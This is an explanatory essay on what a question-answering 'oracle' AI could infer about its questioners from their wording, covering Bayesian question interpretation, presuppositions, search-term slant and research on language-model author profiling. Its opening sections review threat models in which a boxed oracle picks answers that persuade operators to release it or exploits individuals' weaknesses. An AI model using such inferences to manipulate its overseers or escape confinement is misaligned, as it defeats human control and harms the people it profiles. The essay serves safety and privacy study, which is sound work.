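# What an answering system can infer about the people who question it, and how that could help it influence them

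## The setting: a system that sees only the questions put to it

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering people's questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle cannot move objects, spend money or contact anyone except the person who asked. The questioner types a question, the system returns an answer, and nothing else passes between them.

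Even a system that sees only the questions put to it can learn about the people who ask them. Its answers are meant to affect the questioner, but each question also gives it evidence about what the questioner knows, believes and wants, what sort of person they are, and sometimes who they are. People began speculating about how much a system could infer this way, and how far that would help it influence its readers, before they began measuring it.

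### Why researchers proposed oracles, and what worried them

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an AI limited in this way might be safer than an unrestricted one, though still potentially dangerous. One attraction is that a system without a manufacturing base has fewer ways to escape. Another is that a safe oracle should be easier to specify. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, points out that many political and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but all of them would want an oracle to stay confined and answer accurately. Sarma and Hay (2017) report in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that some researchers also hope an oracle could help people design safer autonomous systems later.

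The trouble is that answers are themselves a way of acting on the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, reduce the problem to a very small decision model. A human has just asked a question, and the oracle must pick one output from a list. Most outputs simply end the episode. At least one of them, which they label *e*, eventually leads someone to release the oracle, and release brings the highest reward available. An intelligent reward-maximiser facing that list picks *e*. (They go on to describe designs that remove the incentive or shorten the list.)

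The model is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that *e* exists and that the oracle can tell which output it is. The second assumption is a large one in practice, because identifying *e* depends on knowing the reader. A message that would persuade one operator to open the box might have no effect on another, or alarm them, so a system that cannot tell the two apart has to guess.

Some ways of influencing people require no knowledge of them as individuals. The companion paper describes a hypothetical oracle that offers a world free of poverty and disease, supplies brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or makes itself so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. If these approaches worked, they would work on almost anyone. But the paper also describes an oracle that guesses "the weaknesses of each individual" and exploits rivalries inside the institution that runs it. Whether an oracle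 could do this depends on what it can find out about particular people.

The early evidence does little to show whether a good general argument or one fitted to the particular person is what persuades people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in five informal games against gatekeepers who would earn ten dollars by refusing to let him out. Three of them let him out. Five games with ten-dollar stakes are weak evidence, and the results don't show which kind of argument persuaded those three.

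*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* claims that an advanced oracle could deduce "huge amounts of information from any question we ask". The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. An ideal reasoner would give more weight to shorter explanations of why someone wrote a question, and would treat the simplest as the most likely. Nobody can compute these weights exactly, but a superintelligent system would approximate them better than people can, so people cannot know how much their questions reveal.

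I think this argument shows less than it seems to. If it is right, questioners cannot set an upper limit on what a question reveals by rereading it and finding it harmless. That does not mean the question reveals a lot. A perfect reasoner could infer everything possible from a four-word question and still learn very little that would help it persuade the person who typed it.

### What the incoming text carries, and what it lacks

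Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen a child of 14 kilograms can have, reads the answer, and then types "and if she's already had Calpol?" The subject suggests a parent or carer with a sick child. "She" probably means the child is a girl, and Calpol is a brand of children's paracetamol familiar in Britain but little known in the United States. The person's spelling, punctuation and sentence length form a style that may persist when the topic changes. The order of the questions shows what they thought of first and what they overlooked. Because the second message responds to an answer, it also shows what that answer left unresolved. If the person had written "are you sure?" instead, it would have hinted at how far they trust the system.

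A system can infer things about questioners who never describe themselves. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) separates facts from inferences for this reason. In its example, a system might infer that a user who often handles academic material is a university researcher.

The largest direct study of such text is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and analysed only what the users had typed. A language model flagged personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Few of the flagged messages stated an age (1.5%) or a gender (0.3%), while far more mentioned work, study or daily habits. They then removed the messages that contained explicit self-descriptions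 and used a model to infer each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model beat simple baselines on all three.

However, a chat history reveals more than a list of questions, because people paste in letters, code and drafts over many months. Results from whole histories therefore probably overstate what a system can infer from a few bare questions, and the same caution applies to most of the evidence on this subject.

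The text of a question also comes without the person's voice or face, and without records such as purchases, medical files or lists of friends. The system can learn about the person from three other sources. Its training data may include what the questioner has published under their own name. Web access would let it look people up, though a system that can send its own searches is no longer a pure oracle. Memory can carry material over from earlier conversations. In the experiments of *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a model receives only the accumulated summaries of a user's past sessions and has to choose a value for each of 24 items about that user, or answer "undetermined". With that kind of memory, the system has information about the user even when the question contains none. Writers on oracles tended to want a system without such memory. Sarma and Hay list resetting the system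 after every question among the proposed safeguards, since it would prevent a slow campaign of social engineering.

### Profiling, identifying and influencing

Discussions of this subject often run together three tasks that call for different evidence.

Profiling a person means inferring attributes such as their age, occupation, personality or state of mind. It succeeds when the inference is correct, even if the system doesn't know the person's name. Zaman and Garimella's model could infer that a user was in Brazil without knowing who the user was.

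Identifying a person means linking the text to one known individual. This is much easier with ten candidates than with ten million, and a correct profile may only narrow the candidates from a whole country to a large fraction of it. Identification can also succeed without a profile, if the style of a message matches a body of signed writing. The name may then lead to records that contain far more information about the person than the message did.

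Influencing a person means changing what they believe or do. To show that this happened, a researcher has to compare people who read one answer with similar people who read another, or none. To show that a profile helped, the researcher has to compare a tailored answer with an equally good untailored one, because a plain, well-made argument might persuade a reader the system has no information about. Measuring the profile's accuracy can't replace this comparison, since a system might infer a reader's personality accurately without producing a more persuasive argument.

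The tasks are connected, since a name can lead to a profile, and a profile might improve an attempt at influence. But each step needs its own evidence, and errors carry over from one step to the next. A system that has misjudged its reader may tailor its answer to traits the reader doesn't have.

### Personality scores and what a correlation means

Research on profiling relies heavily on the Big Five, the standard description of personality in psychology. It places each person on five scales:

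- openness to experience: curiosity and a taste for new ideas
- conscientiousness: orderliness and self-discipline
- extraversion: sociability and assertiveness
- agreeableness: warmth and readiness to cooperate
- neuroticism: proneness to worry and low mood

*Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes the traits as continuous and relatively stable, so people differ by degree rather than by type. Researchers usually measure the traits with questionnaires that ask people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves. When a study reports that a model inferred personality with some accuracy, this generally means that the model's estimates agreed with those self-descriptions, which are themselves imperfect.

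The usual measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, we express each person's two scores (the model's and the questionnaire's) as distances from the group average in standard deviations, multiply the two distances for each person, and average the products. The result is 1 when the two distances are equal for every person and 0 when the scores have no linear relation. Because r depends only on positions within the group, a model that rated everyone far too low could still have a high r.

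Psychologists conventionally read values of about .1, .3 and .5 as small, moderate and large, the convention in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*. Those labels give little sense of how often a guess would be right. A more concrete reading takes two people at random and asks how likely it is that the one whom the model rates higher on a trait really is higher. For normally distributed scores the answer is

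P = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The derivation is short. Kendall's tau is the chance that two measures rank a random pair of people the same way, minus the chance that they rank the pair in opposite ways. For normal scores it equals (2/π)·arcsin(r), a result in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). With no ties, the two chances add up to 1, so the chance of agreement is (1 + tau)/2, which gives the formula.

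The psychologist Dunlap gave the same expression another reading, using it to translate a correlation of .40 between the heights of fathers and sons into a 63.1% chance that a taller-than-average father has a taller-than-average son. *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* summarises experiments in which psychology students found probabilities of this general kind easier to understand than the traditional "share of variance explained" (r squared).

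Three values of r are useful reference points. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) reports the lowest and the highest, both from conversations with a chatbot. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) reports the middle one.

| What the model had to go on | Mean r | Chance that the person rated higher is higher | Variance explained |
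|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a plain assistant | .117 | 54% | 1% |
| Facebook posts | .29 | 59% | 8% |
| Chat in which the bot drew out personality | .443 | 65% | 20% |

A coin toss would score 50%. For the model to be right about nine pairs in ten, r would have to reach about .95.

These percentages are approximate, since each r is an average over five traits, and they describe random pairs, many of whom differ very little. The model orders two people more accurately when its ratings of them are far apart. On the same assumption of normal scores, if it rates them two standard deviations apart, the chance that it has them in the right order rises to about 76% at r = .443. At r = .117 the chance rises only to about 57%, so a weak profile is a poor guide even to people who seem to stand out.

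### Accuracy, baselines, precision and recall

For categorical attributes such as gender or country, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. Accuracy means little without a baseline. Of the 1,057 users whom Zaman and Garimella profiled, 697 were men, so a program that always answered "man" would be right 66% of the time. Their model's results work out to about 76%, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than it would seem without the baseline.

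Precision and recall show what kinds of errors a model makes. Precision is the share of its guesses for a category that are correct. When the model answered "woman", it was right 76% of the time, in a group where 34% were women. Recall is the share of a category's members that the model correctly identifies. It identified only 50% of the women, because it mistook many of them for men. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. A weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories according to their size. For gender, the model's weighted F1 was .76, against .52 for the program that always answers "man".

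Precision depends strongly on the base rate, which is how common an attribute is in the group being assessed. Suppose a condition affects 20 people in 1,000, and a system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 16 people who have the condition and 98 who do not, so only 14% of its flags are correct. If half of the group had the condition, about 89% of the system's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

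## What a question shows about its asker's knowledge, goals and beliefs

A reader who knows roughly how people choose their questions can infer things about the person who asked one, using the same base-rate arithmetic that applies to medical conditions. For example, some people are far more likely than others to type "How long does a Schengen visa take?" Few people would bother if they already knew the answer, or if none of their plans depended on it.

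Bayes' rule gives the form of this reasoning:

P(belief, goal | question) ∝ P(question | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term, the prior, is how common a combination of belief and goal is among askers before the question arrives. The term before it, the likelihood, is how often people with that combination would type this question. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader multiplies the two terms for every combination, then scales the products to add up to 1. "Belief" here includes ignorance, since not knowing how long a visa takes also makes some questions more likely.

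When there are only two hypotheses, such as that the asker holds a certain belief or that they don't, odds are easier to work with than probabilities. The odds after the question equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone who holds the belief is to ask the question than someone who doesn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. In practice, the hard part is estimating the ratio.

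### How people choose questions

Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2015), in *Why do you ask?*, derived the likelihood from a model of the asker. She wants to learn about one feature of the world, which they call her goal, and she keeps that goal private. She chooses a question with probability

P(question | goal) ∝ exp(expected information gain − cost)

Information gain is how far an answer shifts her probabilities about that feature. Hawkins and colleagues calculate the shift using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and average it over the possible states of the world. Cost covers things like the length of the question. Because of the exponential, she usually picks a good question but sometimes a worse one.

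An asker who thinks yes and no are equally likely expects to gain one bit of information from a truthful answer to a yes/no question. If she is already 95% sure, she expects to gain only 0.29 bits, and if she is certain, she expects to gain nothing, so even a small effort to ask outweighs the benefit. In the original model, only the asker's goal is private. When her beliefs can vary too, the same formula yields the everyday assumption that people ask about things they don't know and have some use for.

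Hawkins and colleagues tested whether people can infer a questioner's goal from the question by having 114 participants play a guessing game. Four gates hid a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale. The questioner had to find a particular animal but could ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?", and the answerer, who knew where each animal was, could open one gate. Questioners who wanted the poodle could not ask for it by name and tended to ask "dog?". Answerers mostly responded to "dog?" by opening the poodle's gate, even though a dalmatian is also a dog. Someone who wanted the dalmatian would probably have asked "dalmatian?". The predictions of a model that infers the questioner's goal in this way correlated with answerers' choices at .95, compared with .80 for a model that uses only the question's literal meaning.

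Suppose everyone looking for the poodle asks "dog?", one in ten people looking for the dalmatian does, and nobody else does. If the two goals are equally common, 10 out of 11 people who ask "dog?" are looking for the poodle. But the players knew which four questions were available. An oracle has no list of the other questions its questioner considered, so it can only estimate how much the choice reveals.

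The answerer's prior beliefs about what the asker wants can matter as much as the question's wording. In a study by the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979), researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Merchants were more inclined to give the exact price if the caller had begun with "I want to buy some bourbon", and more inclined to say just yes or no if the caller had begun with "I've got $5 to spend". Hawkins and colleagues reproduced the direction of this difference in a model by changing only the prior. For the first opening, they assumed that callers were equally likely to want the price and to want to know whether it exceeded $5. For the second, they made the $5 limit nine times as likely to be what the caller cared about, and the model's probability of giving an exact price fell from .18 to .11. A system that has seen the conversation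 so far can interpret a question better than one that sees only the question.

People routinely make such inferences about strangers. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) asked participants to answer questions as, for example, a bartender at a café that had run out of iced tea but had iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. When asked "Do you have iced tea?", participants most often offered only the iced coffee. A second experiment put the same options in two stories that suggested different reasons for asking, and participants changed what they offered depending on the reason. Only 8% of their answers offered no alternative or other help.

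GPT-3, a language model, did much worse on the second set of stories. It listed everything available in 42% of its answers, compared with 3% for people, and offered only the best alternative in 6%, compared with 33% for people. One worked example with the reasoning spelled out raised the share of answers offering only the best alternative to 45%. An example without the reasoning raised it further, to 54%, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to name a single item. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these figures are no guide to current systems. The inference is also modest, since knowing what a customer would accept instead of iced tea reveals little else about the customer.

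### Presuppositions and questions that lean towards an answer

Askers also reveal beliefs they aren't asking about. "When did Anna stop smoking?" makes sense only from someone who thinks Anna used to smoke and has given up. Linguists call such background assumptions presuppositions. A common test for a presupposition is whether the sentence still implies it when negated. "Anna stopped smoking" and "Anna didn't stop smoking" both imply that she used to smoke, so both presuppose it.

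Presuppositions often contain personal facts. A parent who asks "Why does my son's insulin pump keep beeping at night?" discloses that they have a son who almost certainly has diabetes. This is very strong evidence, because hardly anyone without such a son would type the question. Presuppositions about public matters are weaker evidence. Someone who asks "Why did the council cover up the flood report?" apparently believes that there was a cover-up, whereas "Did the council cover up the flood report?" leaves this open. But people often repeat a story in the words they heard, and they accept premises they doubt to keep a conversation going.

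A yes/no question can show which answer its asker expected. In *Verum Focus in Negative Yes/No Questions and Ladd's p/¬p Ambiguity*, Romero and Han compare "Doesn't John drink?" with "Does John not drink?" The first implies that the speaker believed, or at least expected, that John drinks. The second could come from a host who has no idea and wants to know whether to buy juice. Their work builds on observations that the linguist Robert Ladd published in 1981, including that the form with "n't" at the front is ambiguous. Romero and Han illustrate this ambiguity in a 2004 paper. A speaker who asks "Isn't Jane coming too?" is checking their own belief that Jane is coming, while one who asks "Isn't Jane coming either?" is checking a new suggestion that she isn't. In both cases, the speaker had expected her to come. *Expectation Biases and Context Management* contrasts such questions with plain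 ones like "Is Jane coming?", which only sometimes show an expectation.

*Bias in polar questions* (Domaneschi, Romero and Braun, 2017) measured how often people choose each form. Forty-two English speakers in London saw short stories told in two pictures. The first picture gave them a belief, for example that there was an early train, or left them without one. The second gave evidence for the train, evidence against it, or neither. Participants then picked the most natural question from a list and said it aloud.

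When the second picture was neutral, participants chose "Isn't there a train in the early morning?" or its equivalent 65% of the time if they already believed there was such a train and 16% of the time if they had no belief, a likelihood ratio of about 4. When the second picture suggested there was no such train, the figures were 67% and 24%, and the ratio fell to 2.8. An oracle usually can't tell which situation its questioner is in because it doesn't see what they have just read or heard.

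When people had no earlier belief about the train and had just seen evidence against it, they chose the form "Is there no train in the early morning?" 59% of the time. Someone who types this question has therefore probably come across something suggesting that there is no such train.

These ratios come from people who chose from a list just after a story had given them a belief to express. In ordinary use, someone who expects an early train may well ask "Is there an early train?", which gives no sign of the expectation. The 16% also counts against the theory that "Isn't there…?" always conveys a belief, unless those participants had formed one of their own. Typed questions also lack intonation, which can help show whether "Really? Do you like beer?" expresses disbelief or friendly interest. In a sample of such questions, Domaneschi and colleagues found that speakers who had believed the opposite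 stressed the main verb ("Do you LIKE beer?") in 13 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 19 for speakers with no earlier belief.

### Technical words and missing questions

Vocabulary is evidence of what someone knows. A tenant who asks "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" shows little sign of legal knowledge. The question "Does the section 214 penalty apply if the landlord protected the deposit late?" suggests someone who knows the Housing Act 2004, which covers tenants' deposits in England and Wales, but that could be a housing lawyer or a tenant who has spent an evening on advice sites. Suppose 2% of the people who ask about deposits are lawyers, and lawyers are 20 times as likely as anyone else to word the question this way. Then lawyers ask only about 29% of the questions worded this way. Technical vocabulary is much better evidence that people know a term than of how they learned it. Slightly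 misusing the term would make the asker even less likely to be a lawyer, because specialists rarely make such mistakes.

What a person doesn't ask can also be informative. Someone who asks how to word an appeal against a refused visa, but not whether they have a right to appeal, may already know. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the question was to be expected. If 80% of people who didn't know would have asked, and 10% of people who knew, then the omission is 4.5 times as likely from someone who knows (90% against 20%). If the figures were 5% and 1%, the ratio would be about 1.04, which is practically no evidence. Most unasked questions are ones that nobody had much reason to expect. Even an expected question may be missing only because the person asked someone else.

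### Search terms and existing beliefs

People also reveal their beliefs by which side of a subject they ask about. In one study from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), 768 people rated their beliefs about subjects such as caffeine and future petrol prices, then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis scored the direction of each term on a seven-point scale, which for caffeine ran from health risks to health benefits.

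The direction of people's search terms correlated with their beliefs on all six subjects, with r between .13 and .24. In another study, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was .34. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them lowered the correlation just to .31. If those reports are accurate, most people who slant a search don't mean to, so they are unlikely to notice that their wording reveals something about their beliefs.

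Correlations of .13 and .34 correspond to ordering two people correctly about 54% and 61% of the time, according to the previous section's formula for random pairs. The formula fits poorly here because only 9% to 34% of search terms, depending on the subject, leaned either way. The correlations therefore average over many neutral terms that reveal almost nothing and fewer slanted ones that reveal more.

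The correlation r between people's beliefs and the direction of their terms depends on how many terms are slanted and how far the users of slanted terms lean, and a rough calculation separates the two. Suppose each term scores −1, 0 or +1 for its direction, and slanted terms divide evenly between the two sides. If s is the share of terms that are slanted, and m is how far their users' beliefs lean, on average, from the overall mean in the term's direction, measured in standard deviations, then the covariance of belief and direction is s × m. The standard deviation of the direction scores is √s, so r = m√s and m = r/√s. For the six subjects, m is between 0.26 and 0.58. If the beliefs of people who use a slanted term are normally distributed around that average, with the same spread as in the whole group, they are on the side the term suggests between 60% and 72% of the time, which corresponds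 to likelihood ratios between about 1.5 and 2.6.

Leung and Urminsky also report a much larger correlation, .53, from Google searches after the 2020 American presidential election. The higher a state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump won" or "Trump win" rather than the same phrases with Biden's name. But this correlation is across states, and averaging over so many people removes the individual differences that make a single search hard to interpret. It is also uncertain how well any of these results apply to full questions, which give people more room both to show a slant and to qualify it.

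### From one question to two

Suppose that 30% of the people who ask an oracle about nuclear power believe it is dangerous, and that 30% of those believers use a certain wording, compared with 10% of everyone else. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, which is a little high for a slanted search term and close to what Domaneschi and colleagues found for "Isn't there…?" when the evidence was unfavourable. Out of 1,000 askers, 90 of the 300 believers and 70 of the 700 others use the wording. The probability that an asker believes nuclear power is dangerous therefore rises from 30% to 56% (90/160) for someone who uses the wording, and falls to 25% (210/840) for someone who doesn't.

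Now the same person asks a second question, again with a wording that 30% of believers and 10% of others use. If the two choices of wording are independent within each group, 27 of the 90 believers and 7 of the 70 others used both, and the estimate rises to 27/34, or 79%. Each wording triples the odds that the person is a believer, from 3:7 to 9:7 and then to 27:7.

Independence between questions is a strong assumption, because people have habits of phrasing unrelated to the subject. In the English experiment by Domaneschi and colleagues, participants phrased 17 questions in the word order of a statement, and 11 of those came from two of the 42 participants. Two questions may also share a source, such as a news report the person has just read about a reactor.

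To see what dependence does, suppose that some of the people who used the first wording go on to use the second automatically, whatever they believe, while the rest choose afresh. If c is the share who do so automatically, the likelihood ratio for the second question is

(c + 0.3(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

| Share who repeat automatically | Ratio for the second question | Estimate after both questions |
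|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 79% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 60% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 56% |

If a fifth of people repeat themselves automatically, the second question adds less than half of what it otherwise would. A system that multiplied the ratios as if the questions were independent would get 79% in every row. The same problem limits what a system can learn from a long series of questions.

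A person's questions can also depend on the system's earlier answers. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and afterwards their beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase. The same thing happened on four of the topics when people read answers from ChatGPT instead of search results. A second question may therefore reflect the first answer as much as the person's earlier beliefs. If the system guessed a belief and answered in agreement with it, as some systems tend to, the next question could seem to confirm a guess that was wrong when the system made it.

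### When the question is not the asker's own

People often ask questions in someone else's words or for someone else's purposes. "Can you eat grapefruit while taking statins?" might come from a patient, a patient's daughter or a carer planning meals. A system can reasonably infer that whoever asks is unsure of the answer, but if it concludes that the asker takes statins, it will be wrong about the daughter and the carer.

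A teacher who asks a chatbot her pupils' homework questions to see whether it can do them already knows the answers. She still fits the model of information gain, because she wants to learn how the system will reply. But a system that doesn't consider that goal will mistake her for a beginner.

When people play devil's advocate, their questions can be evidence against the belief they suggest. A supporter of nuclear power who is preparing for a debate has good reason to ask for the strongest arguments against it, while a committed opponent may already know them. Among people preparing for debates, the likelihood ratio for believing that nuclear power is dangerous could therefore be below 1, in which case the question should lower the estimated probability that the asker believes this.

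When someone copies a question, its vocabulary, presuppositions and slant come from whoever wrote the original. When Leung and Urminsky asked participants for search terms of their own, some pasted in whole paragraphs from websites, which the researchers excluded before asking other people to rate the terms. Pasted text does show what a person has read and thought worth pasting. The searches that Leung and Urminsky assigned at random revealed nothing about the participants, because each wording was equally likely whatever the participant knew, wanted or believed (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). A system that saw only the searches could not have known that they were assigned.

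To extend the nuclear example to such cases, suppose that a quarter of the askers are passing on someone else's question, copying one or using one to test the system, and that they use the slanted wording at the overall rate of 16% whatever they believe. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2.3, and the estimate after one question falls from 56% to 50%. If these people do the same throughout the session, two slanted questions raise the estimate to 69% instead of 79%. For people in that quarter, the right estimate is still 30% however many slanted questions they type, but the system can't identify them unless they say what they are doing. Some do say, though people also write "asking for a friend" when the question is about themselves.

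## Inferring age, place, occupation and other attributes from text

A system can infer an asker's age, home town or job from the wording of a question by the same reasoning it uses to infer their beliefs. Researchers call this author profiling. The older, statistical method counts words and sequences of characters, then uses a classifier trained on texts by writers whose attributes are known to make a guess from the counts. The newer method gives the text to a language model, which can pick out a single clue and reason from it using general knowledge about the world.

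### Counting words

One common classifier, logistic regression, gives each word a weight and adds the weights together. To separate under-18s from adults, it would use

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that the writer is under 18, x₁ is how often the first word occurs, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is the starting value for a text with none of the words in it. Adding logarithms multiplies odds, so each word acts much like a likelihood ratio. Suppose that each "homework" triples the odds that the writer is under 18 and each "mortgage" divides them by ten. A message with one of each ends up with 0.3 times the starting odds.

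This method can combine hundreds of weak signals, including how often people write "the" and "of", which can hint at their age without their intending it. But a program that counts single words handles context badly. For example, it can't directly tell whose homework a message is about.

Argamon, Koppel and colleagues set out the approach in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (2009). In 2013 Schwartz and colleagues applied a version of it to the Facebook messages of about 75,000 volunteers, using the data to find the telling words and phrases instead of starting from fixed lists. PAN, a yearly competition in digital forensics and the measurement of writing style, began setting author-profiling tasks the same year. The 2018 task was to tell from 100 tweets whether their writer was a man or a woman. Half the writers were men and half were women, and the best program using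 only English text was right 82% of the time, according to *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023).

They then gave the task to GPT-4, a general language model, without training it on any of the labelled tweets. It was correct for 1,715 of 1,900 writers, or 90%. The comparison is approximate, because they had no access to the competition's test set and used writers from its training data instead.

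### Reasoning from a clue

In one of their examples, someone complains online about an intersection on their commute where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane. The phrase is probably too rare for a word-counting program to give it a useful weight, but GPT-4 could draw on anything in its training data about hook turns. The word "commute" also suggests that the writer lives in the area, since a tourist might mention a hook turn but is unlikely to commute through one.

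*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a longer example. The writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. They also remember coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The first three clues point to Doha, which has a well-known district called Industrial Area. The memory of the Games leads to an estimated age of 28 to 33, which shows how a model's reasoning can sound precise and still contain an unsupported assumption. Taking 2026 as the present, the range is right only if the writer was between 12 and 17 at the time, but a seven-year-old could also have watched the ceremony and would now be 23.

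One inferred attribute can also support a guess about another. Staab and colleagues tested this on American census records, which contain no prose. For 1,000 New York residents born abroad, they gave GPT-4 a few facts about each person, such as district, occupation and citizenship, and asked it to infer another, such as income. On income, gender and place of birth, it nearly matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 such records. A model that has inferred where someone lives and what they do for work can make a reasonable guess at their income even if they never mention money, though its accuracy is limited by how well base rates for similar people predict income.

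### The Reddit profiles

The main experiment in *Beyond Memorization* made language models the standard tool for this work. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public profiles from Reddit, a site of thousands of forums called subreddits. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers read the comments, recorded whatever they could infer about eight attributes, and rated their certainty and the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5. They could see which subreddit each comment came from, and for the hardest cases they could search the web.

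They then gave nine models the comments without the subreddit names and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute. Only labels with a certainty of at least 3 counted, which left 1,066 of 1,184. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | Profiles with a label (of 520) | GPT-4's first guess correct |
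|---|---|---|
| Sex | 60% | 97.8% |
| Location | 48% | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 32% | 91.5% |
| Age | 29% | 78.3% |
| Education | 24% | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 15% | 71.6% |
| Income | 10% | 62.5% |
| Place of birth | 10% | 92.7% |

The scoring for age was fairly loose, since a guess of a specific age counted as correct if it was within five years. For income, the model chose from five bands, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The income score is also based on only 40 labels.

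The claim that GPT-4 came close to human performance needs some care, because its answers were scored against human labels. A correct answer counted as wrong if the labeller had made a mistake, and a wrong answer counted as correct if the labeller had made the same mistake. Agreement between labellers gives a better idea of how well people do. Two labellers went through about a quarter of the data, and where both were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, or 90%. GPT-4 matched a labeller somewhat less often than that, though it did not have the subreddit names.

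The difference in effort is much larger. Labelling took two people a week, or about 112 hours. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, compared with an estimated $2,250 for the human labour. It was always possible to profile one person by reading their posts, but in 2023 it became much faster and cheaper to profile everyone on a forum.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments. They gave several models the first part of each of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced little beyond familiar jokes, quotations and web addresses.

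Some of the result comes from reading what people had said about themselves rather than from inference. About a quarter of the labels were at the easiest level, where a typical comment mentions having a master's degree. Another 47% were at the second level, where a writer might recall being six at the time of the 1969 moon landing. Harder examples include a Swiss writer who mentions "RS", the compulsory military training for Swiss men, and someone baptised near ruins that are half in the British Museum, which points to Athens.

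Staab and colleagues tested what GPT-4 could infer without explicit statements by running the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out names, places, dates, ages and other numbers. Accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%, so GPT-4 could still use slang or context to correctly locate more than half of the writers with a location label. Across the five attributes that the tool covered, accuracy on the easiest labels fell from 85% to 44%. Accuracy on the hardest labels barely changed, with a difference of one label, but there were only 13 of them.

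Larger models did better. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 51%, and a version ten times its size scored 66%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results probably understate how well current systems recognise obscure clues.

### Checking guesses against what writers report

Labellers can only record what a text suggests, so a study that relies on their labels leaves out people whose writing is misleading. *Language Models Model Us*, a research post from 2024, avoided this problem by using essays from a dating site whose members had also filled in their age, gender and other details. GPT-3.5, an older model, read about 300 words per person and chose between categories. The baseline for comparison was a guess based only on how common each category was.

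| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education (college or not) | 56% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

For sexual orientation, the model did much worse than a program that always answered "straight". It gave too much weight to hints in the essays and too little to the base rate.

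The post also scored the model's confidence, using the Brier score. This adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each category and the correct value, which is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, an even split between two categories scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. On age, GPT-3.5 was right more often than the baseline but scored slightly worse, 0.53 against 0.50, because it gave far too much probability to its wrong guesses. When the researchers rescaled its probabilities to match how often it was right, the score improved to 0.31, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. Anyone acting on a profile, including a system deciding how to phrase an answer, would need to know how far to trust each guess as well as the guess itself.

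Removing every profile that contained a word giving away the writer's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88% in that comparison. A change of subject mattered more, and accuracy on gender was 80% on essays that students had written on set topics. These essays are more like questions to an answering system than dating profiles are, because the students were asked to discuss something other than themselves.

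In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) studied shorter texts, which were also Reddit comments, although the paper calls them "chat-like text fragments". The commenters had stated their gender, age or country elsewhere on the site. A small language model converted each comment into a list of numbers, and simple classifiers, including logistic regression, learned to predict the attribute from those numbers. The final tests covered more than a million comments.

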